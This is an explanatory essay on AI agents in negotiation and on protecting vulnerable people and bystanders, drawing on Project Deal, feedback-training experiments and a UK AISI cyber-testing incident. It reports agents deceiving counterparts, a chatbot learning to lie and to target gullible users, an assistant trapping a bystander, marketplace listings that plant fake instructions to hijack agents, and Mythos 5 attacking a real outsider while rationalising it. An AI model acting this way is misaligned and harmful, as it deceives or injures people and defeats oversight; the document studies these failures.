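For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

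Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, people with Opus had no systematic advantage in what they were selling. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods in person.

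| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so each price effect was roughly an eighth of the average price. Together, the effects imply that the same item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In an extreme case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

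These estimates could be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They also had more information than most users would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets. Someone who sees only the $38 bike sale has even less reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65. Still, a survey this small could have missed a modest difference in how people felt.

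Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for nearly all of the gap. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

The participants were 69 volunteers from one AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues, and only 52 of them finished the survey. Both models came from the same developer. Anthropic points out that it did not make the market especially competitive, so companies trying to profit from weaker agents might create larger gaps.

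### Losses in simulated negotiations

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate over real cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The researchers gave the seller the estimated wholesale cost and the buyer one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price.

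A comparison of the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did against the same seller, and weak sellers accepted prices 7 to 14% lower. The average price was about $1.4 million, so homes dominate these figures.

Zhu and colleagues describe the largest loss as the seller earning 14% less, but 14% is the fall in price, and profit must fall by a larger percentage. If a home costs the seller $800,000 and would otherwise sell for $1 million, a 14% lower price cuts the profit by 70%.

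Some agents also broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For o4-mini, a stronger model, the rates were 3.0% and 0.3%. No model went over budget when the budget covered the retail price, so the overspending affected the buyers with the least money. Agents for buyers with generous budgets often revealed the budget when asked, sellers raised the price towards it, and some agents then paid more than the listed price.

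Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a retailer and a supplier agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Both agents had instructions to reject any contract on which they expected a loss. Basic models still accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for the most capable ones.

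Those rates come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself, so they do not measure how often a strong agent pushes a weak one into a loss. Most of the failures came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third basic model, which does reason, failed in 2.9% of cases.

The most common mistake was to overestimate the retailer's revenue. The retailer's expected profit is

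π = r × E[min(D, q)] − T

where r is the retail price, D is the uncertain demand, q is the quantity ordered and T is the payment to the supplier. E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the retailer can expect to sell, which is lower than the number it orders. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with an average of 40 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the retailer buys 50 units for $2,500 to resell at $60 each. An agent that assumes every unit will sell expects $3,000 in revenue and a profit of $500. In fact, the retailer can expect to sell about 39 units for $2,350, a loss of $150.

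Liang and Xu also paired a strong model, GPT-5.2, with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the total gains, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the total gains were about the same as when each model faced itself, so the stronger model took a larger share without creating more value.

### Which agent is the stronger one?

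A generally more capable model does not always bargain better. When Liang and Xu paired the top models of different companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, though it did much better as a buyer.

The instructions can also matter more than they did in Project Deal. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal lost with each extra round of bargaining. Their design explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, but these settings accounted for 90% of that explained variation. A precise number may affect an agent's behaviour more than a general request to be tough. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for agents over about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu cite a later version of that work as evidence that such instructions strongly influence the results.

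Some earlier research found no advantage for better models. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small models bargain over a house for which the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. Humans typically settled at $230,000, while the models often ended up at one extreme, regardless of which side was in the stronger position. But each model negotiated only with a copy of itself, so the study could not show whether a better model would beat a worse one.

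It is also unclear how well agents exploit what they know. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that knowing the other side's preferences gave agents little advantage and often helped the other side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models and found that results varied widely between them. They scored each price negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. When both agents learned each other's exact limits, rather than just whether a profitable deal was possible, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

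### Markets with many agents

In a larger market, an agent also has to find the right business and compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents ordered from agents representing restaurants and contractors. When given the three best matches, some models got customers nearly the best possible results. Qwen3-14B did badly, sometimes stopping before paying or buying far too much.

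Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time. This gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. A small restaurant with a slow agent could therefore lose customers to a worse and more expensive competitor, even if those customers had capable agents.

Weaker agents were also easier to manipulate. Some businesses in the simulation put fake system instructions in their descriptions, telling agents to choose them. This often diverted all payments from customers using GPT-4o and two smaller models to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a stronger agent is better able to find and exploit such a flaw in its counterpart.

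Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that people can be at a disadvantage because they have no agent, a worse agent or fewer agents. Having more agents can be an advantage because a company could run hundreds in parallel to search for customers who accept bad terms. But agents could also reduce inequality by comparing prices and spotting deceptive offers for people who can't afford a professional adviser. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could weaken the power of online platforms over their users. Someone with a weak agent may therefore get worse deals than people with strong agents, but still be better off than with no agent.

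### Whose loss is it?

Haiku sold the bike for $38 in one of the hypothetical markets. Had the sale been carried out, the bike's owner would have received $27 less than from Opus's sale. Haiku would have lost nothing, because it had no money or bike of its own. An agent can be the less capable party in a negotiation while its principal bears all the financial harm.

The studies measure this second kind of harm, mostly for imaginary principals. Researchers gave the simulated buyers and sellers budgets, costs and payoffs, then calculated what each would have lost. Project Deal involved real people and belongings, but three of its four markets were hypothetical.

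None of these studies examines whether a bad deal can harm the agent itself. The closest case is a purchase in Project Deal, where a participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5 and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf. If the agent had overpaid, the participant would have borne the cost. The case for protecting the people behind weak agents does not depend on whether AI systems have interests of their own.

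### What a margin could look like

**Automatic checks.** Liang and Xu recommend that when basic models negotiate, a separate program check both sides' expected profit and block any contract that would lose either side money. In the retailer example, the program would reject the $2,500 payment. A spending cap is simpler, because the payment system can refuse any purchase above it, whatever the agent has agreed to. Both checks work after the agent has made a mistake. The stronger side loses only deals that the other principal had already ruled out.

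The checks need private information, such as a company's costs, so each side would have to run its own checks or trust a third party. They also do little about an unfair split. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30, both $38 and $65 would pass.

**Price bands.** A marketplace could let agents close deals on their own only within, say, 20% of a reference price, and ask both principals to confirm anything else. With a reference price of $50 for the bike, a deal at $38 or $65 would need their confirmation. This would limit how much a strong agent could extract, and would alert people to bad prices they might otherwise miss. But a strong seller could aim for the top of the band. Unusual goods may have no sensible reference price, and some sellers gladly accept less for a quick sale.

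EU law already gives consumers a 14-day cooling-off period in which they can withdraw from most online purchases from businesses. The same right could apply to deals between agents, including those in which the consumer is the seller. But people use such a right only if they realise something is wrong, and the participants in Project Deal mostly did not. The right would work better if a second program compared the price with those of similar sales and told the consumer about large differences.

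Marketplaces could disclose how capable each agent is, so that people know when they are at a disadvantage. A general ranking could mislead them, as Qwen3-Max's weak results as a seller show, so a score for bargaining in a particular role would be more useful. Publishing such scores could also help strong agents find easy targets, so it may be better to warn only the weaker agent's principal.

Giving agents more information about the buyers and sellers can also make outcomes worse. In auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, revealing everyone's exact values and costs to the agents made them demand so much that many profitable trades failed. With Claude Opus 5.5, the market achieved 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked.

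Disclosure could also let agents deal only with others of similar ability, which *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists as a proposed remedy. This would prevent the most unequal negotiations, but it could also exclude people with weak agents from the best offers if the businesses making those offers all used strong agents.

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent of decent quality. They compare this to what Rawls called primary goods, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on one provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch.

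Liang and Xu's results suggest that moving everyone from a basic to a mid-tier model would have prevented nearly all the loss-making contracts. But GPT-5-mini, a mid-tier model, still got the smaller share against GPT-5.2. A minimum standard for agents would therefore protect people from losses better than from poor deals, and it would have to rise as other agents improved.

The standard should also cover knowing what not to reveal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests this by replaying a negotiation with and without a revealing sentence to measure how much the sentence harmed the user's outcome. In the same test, simulated companies may ignore valid evidence until the agent escalates the complaint, so an agent that politely gives up would also fail its user.

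### Should a strong agent settle for less?

All these measures restrict or support agents from the outside. A margin could also mean that a strong agent deliberately leaves more for a weak one, which conflicts directly with the strong agent's duty to its own principal.

Suppose a seller would accept €4,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to €6,000. Any price in between produces the same total gain of €2,000 and only changes how they split it. If the buyer's agent could get the car for €4,400 but chooses to pay €4,700 because the seller's agent is weak, the seller gains €300 at the buyer's expense. This concession mostly transfers money, whereas a car that slows down for a child reduces total harm.

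The transfer could still do some good if the seller needed the €300 more. But having a weak agent is a poor sign of need. A wealthy seller might use a free agent because the price of one old car hardly matters, while a buyer on a low income might have paid for a good agent to stretch their savings. Parfit's priority view would support the discount only if the seller were worse off overall. A rule that favoured weak agents would also reward people for pretending to have one.

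In more complex deals, restraint can increase the two sides' combined gain. Erdogan and colleagues had agents trade two kinds of goods that each side valued differently. In one negotiation between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the agents knew only which good the other side preferred. They traded two units of one good for two of the other and reached the maximum total gain. When they knew the exact values, one agent demanded two units for one. It gained more, but the total fell to 75% of the maximum. If it had given up that demand, its principal would have lost less than the other side gained, which makes this case much closer to the example of the slowing car.

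The same can happen where customers cannot judge what they need, as at a garage. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that the fraud rate among simulated sellers was close to either 100% or zero, depending on the goal researchers gave them. Total gains were highest when the sellers' goals included other people's interests. An agent that refuses to sell an unnecessary repair loses its principal a sale but prevents waste.

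Principals probably lose less money by having their agents be honest than by having them give discounts. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which agents either worked alone or could consult a simulated user. With a user involved, agents earned 13.7% more on average, but their rate of misconduct towards the other side, such as inventing competing buyers or misstating earlier offers, roughly doubled. Misconduct was unrelated to how much the agents earned, and when the user sent only neutral messages, the misconduct persisted but the extra earnings disappeared. The lack of correlation does not prove that banning misconduct would leave earnings unchanged, but it gives principals little reason to want their agents to misbehave.

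People might agree to a wider margin in advance if they expected to have the weaker agent about as often as the stronger one. This resembles the German ethics commission's vaccination argument, which relies on nobody knowing beforehand who will be harmed. The argument fails if large companies always have the best agents. A mandatory discount would then be a lasting transfer from those companies to their customers. Some voters might want that, but for fairness rather than safety.

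An agent can accept a worse deal without failing its principal when the principal wants to be generous. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that he was trading with colleagues and that it was important to be seen as nice and "not a haggler". An agent that accepted a little less on his behalf would be doing what he asked, but it would be failing him if it gave away the same money without asking. Developers could ask every user how hard to bargain, and which tactics to avoid, before the agent makes its first offer.

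## How can software agents be made careful with people who are easier to harm?

Developers can give an agent rules about children or people in crisis, or they can include other people's interests in the objective they train it to maximise. Both methods can fail if training also rewards the agent for exploiting the people it should protect. In experiments from 2024, AI models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible to it, while treating everyone else well.

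### Learning to target gullible users

Chatbot developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at almost no cost and train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible effects of this training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and mostly used a copy of it to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

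Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed without users being able to see it, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage users who described a bad habit. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medication from work was a clever plan.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did, and gave the chatbot a short description of each user, which implied that the user was gullible or independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the gullible users' harmful habits and gave the others sound advice.

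A threshold like the cautious car's shows why. Let p be the probability that a user is gullible, g the approval that a harmful answer gains from a gullible user, and l the approval it loses from anyone else. The harmful answer pays when

p > l / (g + l)

Unlike the car, which slows down when it is unsure, this chatbot behaves well while it is unsure and does harm once it is confident. If g and l are equal, the threshold is 50%. To reach that threshold when only 2% of users are gullible, the chatbot needs a cue that is at least 49 times as common among gullible users as among other users. An explicit description can easily be that strong a cue.

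Withholding a user's age or health from an agent may protect their privacy, but would not necessarily protect them from exploitation. In further tests where half the users were gullible, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference in the opening information about the two groups, and the chatbot learned to do harm even faster. When they gave it the same opening information for both groups, it had to work out who was gullible from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with others.

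The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips, which let it avoid reporting a failure.

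Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gullible users. Even a tester who sampled 50 realistic conversations at random would have a 36% chance of encountering no gullible users.

The models were small, the users were simulated, and some situations were contrived, such as a booking tool that always failed. Larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. There is also some evidence from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people excessively. The company said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But the update flattered users in general, so the episode supports the worry about training on approval more than the finding about targeting.

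### Counting a bystander's options

Some researchers have proposed training an assistant to widen a person's options, which requires neither the person's approval nor a guess about what they want. They measure options by *empowerment*:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's possible actions over the next few steps, S is the resulting situation, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If someone can reliably bring about any of n different situations, their empowerment is log₂ n bits, so someone with eight such situations has 3 bits.

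Suppose a robot works for Ann, who is stuck behind a heavy box in a shared corridor, while her neighbour Ben can move freely. The robot can push the box to Ben's end or into a corner, where it would be slightly in both people's way.

| What the robot does | Places Ann can reach | Places Ben can reach | Total places | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4.0 bits |
| Pushes the box to Ben's end | 12 | 3 | 15 | 5.2 bits |
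| Leaves the box in the corner | 7 | 7 | 14 | 5.6 bits |

A robot that considers only Ann's options pushes the box to Ben's end. A robot that adds up the places both people can reach does the same, because Ann gains more than Ben loses. A robot that adds up their empowerment chooses the corner instead, because empowerment is logarithmic, so going from three places to seven is worth more than going from seven to twelve. The measure therefore gives extra weight to whoever ends up with fewer options, much as Parfit's priority view does for wellbeing.

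Such weights need to depend on the options people end up with, not the options they start with. Ann starts with the fewest, so a robot that counted each of her places double for that reason would push the box to Ben's end.

Developers could also subtract a penalty for every place Ben loses, but they would have to decide how much his freedom should count relative to Ann's. If each place he loses cancels fewer than 1.25 of Ann's, the robot still blocks him. Between 1.25 and 5, it uses the corner. Above 5, it does nothing and Ann stays stuck.

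The penalty must also reflect what Ben can do, rather than what the robot can do. Researchers such as Krakovna and Turner developed side-effect penalties that measure how an action changes what the machine itself can reach or achieve. A robot that can easily pull the box out again loses very little by that measure, even if Ben cannot move the box at all.

Capping each person's loss separately avoids setting an exchange rate between different people's losses. If no action may remove more than a quarter of anyone's options, Ben must keep at least six places, so the robot uses the corner. This resembles the cap on each road user's risk in the car planner of Geisslinger and colleagues. However, permitted losses add up, and if three robots in turn each take a quarter of what Ben has left, he keeps only 42% of his original options. The cap would have to apply to the robots' combined effect, which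 is difficult when they belong to different people.

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants on a simulated grid where a user and a bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal. Both could stand on the goal square at once, so they were not competing. An assistant whose training counted only the user's options learned to push a box into a hallway and shut the bystander in. This harm was unnecessary, because the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside.

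Yang and colleagues then tried 110 arrangements of the goal and of a key that both people had to touch first. The assistant reduced the bystander's options in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. All the arrangements had the same walls and a hallway only one person wide, and the user always started trapped in a corner, so these numbers do not estimate how often the problem would occur in a home or hospital.

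Making the assistant weaker did not protect the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, yet harmed the bystander about as much. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps. It did this more and more as training went on, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective largely solved the problem. Across the 106 arrangements, the bystander gained options in 52% and had no significant change in the rest. But the user earned less reward, and the assistant had to know what actions the bystander could take, which would be hard on a busy hospital ward. If Ben used a wheelchair, the box in the corner might block him completely, and a robot that assumed he could squeeze past would count options he did not have.

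### Rules for minors and people in crisis

Developers of commercial chatbots publish rules for them. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should put teenagers' safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals, and encourage them to seek support from people offline. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and uses software that detects signs of a crisis and points people to helplines.

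Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That share is much smaller than the 2% in the experiments. Worse answers to people in crisis would hardly change ChatGPT's average rating, so developers need to test separately how it treats them.

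Rules for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their accounts and how they use the service. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for under-18s, which an adult can undo by proving their age, for example with a selfie. The design accepts some inconvenience to adults in order to protect minors, as a car does when it treats an unclear figure as a child.

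Age estimates from selfies are also imprecise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the best average error on one set of visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 over a decade. If errors averaging 3.1 years followed a bell curve centred on the true age, about 22% of 15-year-olds would appear to be 18 or older. Requiring an estimated age of 25 would let through only about 0.5% of 15-year-olds, but would also reject about 90% of 20-year-olds. This margin is practical only if young adults have another way to prove their age.

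### The vulnerable consumer

Consumer law has long recognised that a practice can be harmless to most people and unfair to a few. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, courts normally ask how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. They instead consider its effect on an average member of a particular group if the practice is likely to affect only that group, the group is clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

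This standard seems to fit the chatbot in the experiments. An average user received sound advice, so only a test based on gullible users would reveal the problem. But a company might argue that it could not have foreseen which people its model would learn to exploit, especially if the model relied on an arbitrary cue such as favourite colour. The categories may also miss temporary vulnerability, such as grief, although the European Commission advised in 2021 that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation and that the directive's list is not exhaustive.

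Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so regulators need not prove that a developer intended it. However, the ban probably doesn't cover most modest bargaining losses, because the harm must be significant.

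In the United States, state attorneys general have turned to existing consumer protection law. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first such case by a state. Florida sued OpenAI in June. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks.

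On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages.

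OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August. The states still have to prove their allegations. The 2024 experiments make it plausible that training for approval can harm vulnerable users, but they are not evidence of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT or what caused any particular injury.

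Most public debate concerns children, but adults can be vulnerable too. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that a separate investigation, led by New York and California, also covers older people. Age estimation would not help most vulnerable adults, because a lonely 80-year-old and an adult in a mental health crisis both belong in the adult version.

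### People who never chose to deal with the agent

Rules for users do not protect people who are not users. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

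UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safeguards, so the rate does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

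During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

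After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

Unlike a car that fails to recognise a child, Mythos 5 could identify the maintainer as a real person who would be harmed, but this did not change what it did. The explicit prohibition worked much better, which is a reason to give agents firm limits as well as information about whom they might hurt. Still, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays despite a direct instruction not to, which is far too often for a prohibition to be the only protection. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said,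 when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

The models' reasoning also resembled what Williams and colleagues had found two years earlier, when their chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they did not have the training data to check.

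In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.3% and 0%. The later Anthropic models may be more careful, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

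A person outside the test could not have set a spending cap, turned on parental controls or told the agent to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore argue that testers must also build environments in which a model cannot harm outsiders even if it tries, which adds a second layer of protection, as in the Safe System approach. Developers cannot fully cut off an agent that needs the internet to do its job, but they can require a person's approval before it contacts strangers or changes anything that belongs to them.

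## What does extra caution cost, and who pays?

Extra caution mostly causes delays, usually for the machine's own users. It can also affect other people. Hard braking has injured test drivers, and stalled robotaxis have got in the way of emergency crews. Companies publish too little information for anyone to weigh most of these drawbacks against the injuries that caution prevents.

### The freezing robot problem

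A robot that rejects every path with a noticeable risk can end up with no path to take. Trautman and Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). It arises because predictions of where people will walk become less certain further into the future.

Suppose two people 2.5 m apart are walking side by side towards a delivery robot and will reach it in 3 seconds. The standard deviation of the software's prediction of each person's sideways position grows by 30 cm per second. If the robot must keep two standard deviations clear, it has to stay 1.8 m from each of them. The two zones overlap, so the robot stops, although it is 60 cm wide and would have fitted between them with almost a metre to spare on each side.

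Prediction is hard even over short periods. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) studied 137 adults crossing in front of automated cars in Boston and Singapore. Its model correctly identified whether a person was speeding up or slowing down only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Better predictions alone would not solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is heading, because it doesn't expect anyone to make room. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted everybody's path together, including the robot's. Their method starts with a separate prediction for each person. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair, at every moment:

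1 − αe^(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep, and α, which is close to 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. Combinations of paths in which two of them nearly collide become very unlikely, while those in which each steps aside a little remain plausible. The robot follows its own path from the most likely combination. Trautman and colleagues tested this planner in 2013 in a study with 488 runs through crowds, and found that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than twice as often.

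*Frozone* (2020) instead steers the robot away from areas where it is likely to freeze. The robot froze less often than with earlier methods, but could not avoid freezing altogether without people's cooperation. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a robot that could ask for that cooperation by speaking to people or touching them to clear its path.

A robot that relies on people to step aside shifts part of the burden onto them. A wheelchair user on a narrow pavement may have nowhere to go, and a blind pedestrian may not know that they need to move. The robot should therefore rely on people to step aside only when they can.

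### A game that pedestrians can always win

A cautious car may also encourage people to exploit it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose if neither does. The invented figures below are losses in seconds, with a collision counted as a very large loss.

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
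|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 5 | Pedestrian loses 1,000,000, car loses 10,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 10, car loses 5 | Pedestrian loses 10, car loses 0 |

If the car fails to stop with probability q, the pedestrian loses 1,000,000q seconds on average by crossing and 10 seconds by waiting. Crossing is therefore better only if q is below 1 in 100,000. Few people would trust a human driver that much, since the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. If a car always stops, q is close to zero and the pedestrian does best by crossing every time.

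*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes a possible 2050 in which cars are so cautious that pedestrians cross wherever they like, children play basketball on residential streets, and Manhattan and San Francisco are gridlocked. Millard-Ball did not see this as entirely bad, because people might walk and cycle more. The scenario depends on cars having enough room to stop.

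### How people treat real driverless cars

Some people test a safety system when they know it is there. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small automated vehicle. A passenger could cut its power in an emergency and had to do so three times. All three pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive. But the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, so a collision would probably not have hurt anyone.

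Drivers also seem to leave less room when they cut in front of automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured these gaps in Waymo's recordings. The median gap was 7.6 m in front of a Waymo and 9.6 m in front of a human driver. However, gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymos (9% against 14%). In 91% of the Waymo cases, the other car was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not closing. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymos, or they may have correctly learned that Waymos brake reliably.

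Pedestrians in traffic appear more cautious than Millard-Ball predicted. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, examined close encounters in six American cities. Pedestrians averaged 1.08 metres per second near test cars with conspicuous sensors and 1.28 near ordinary cars. In data generated by their model, pedestrians gave way in 46% of encounters with automated cars and 37% with human-driven ones. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 153 people, the most common choice, at 41%, was to wait until the car had stopped.

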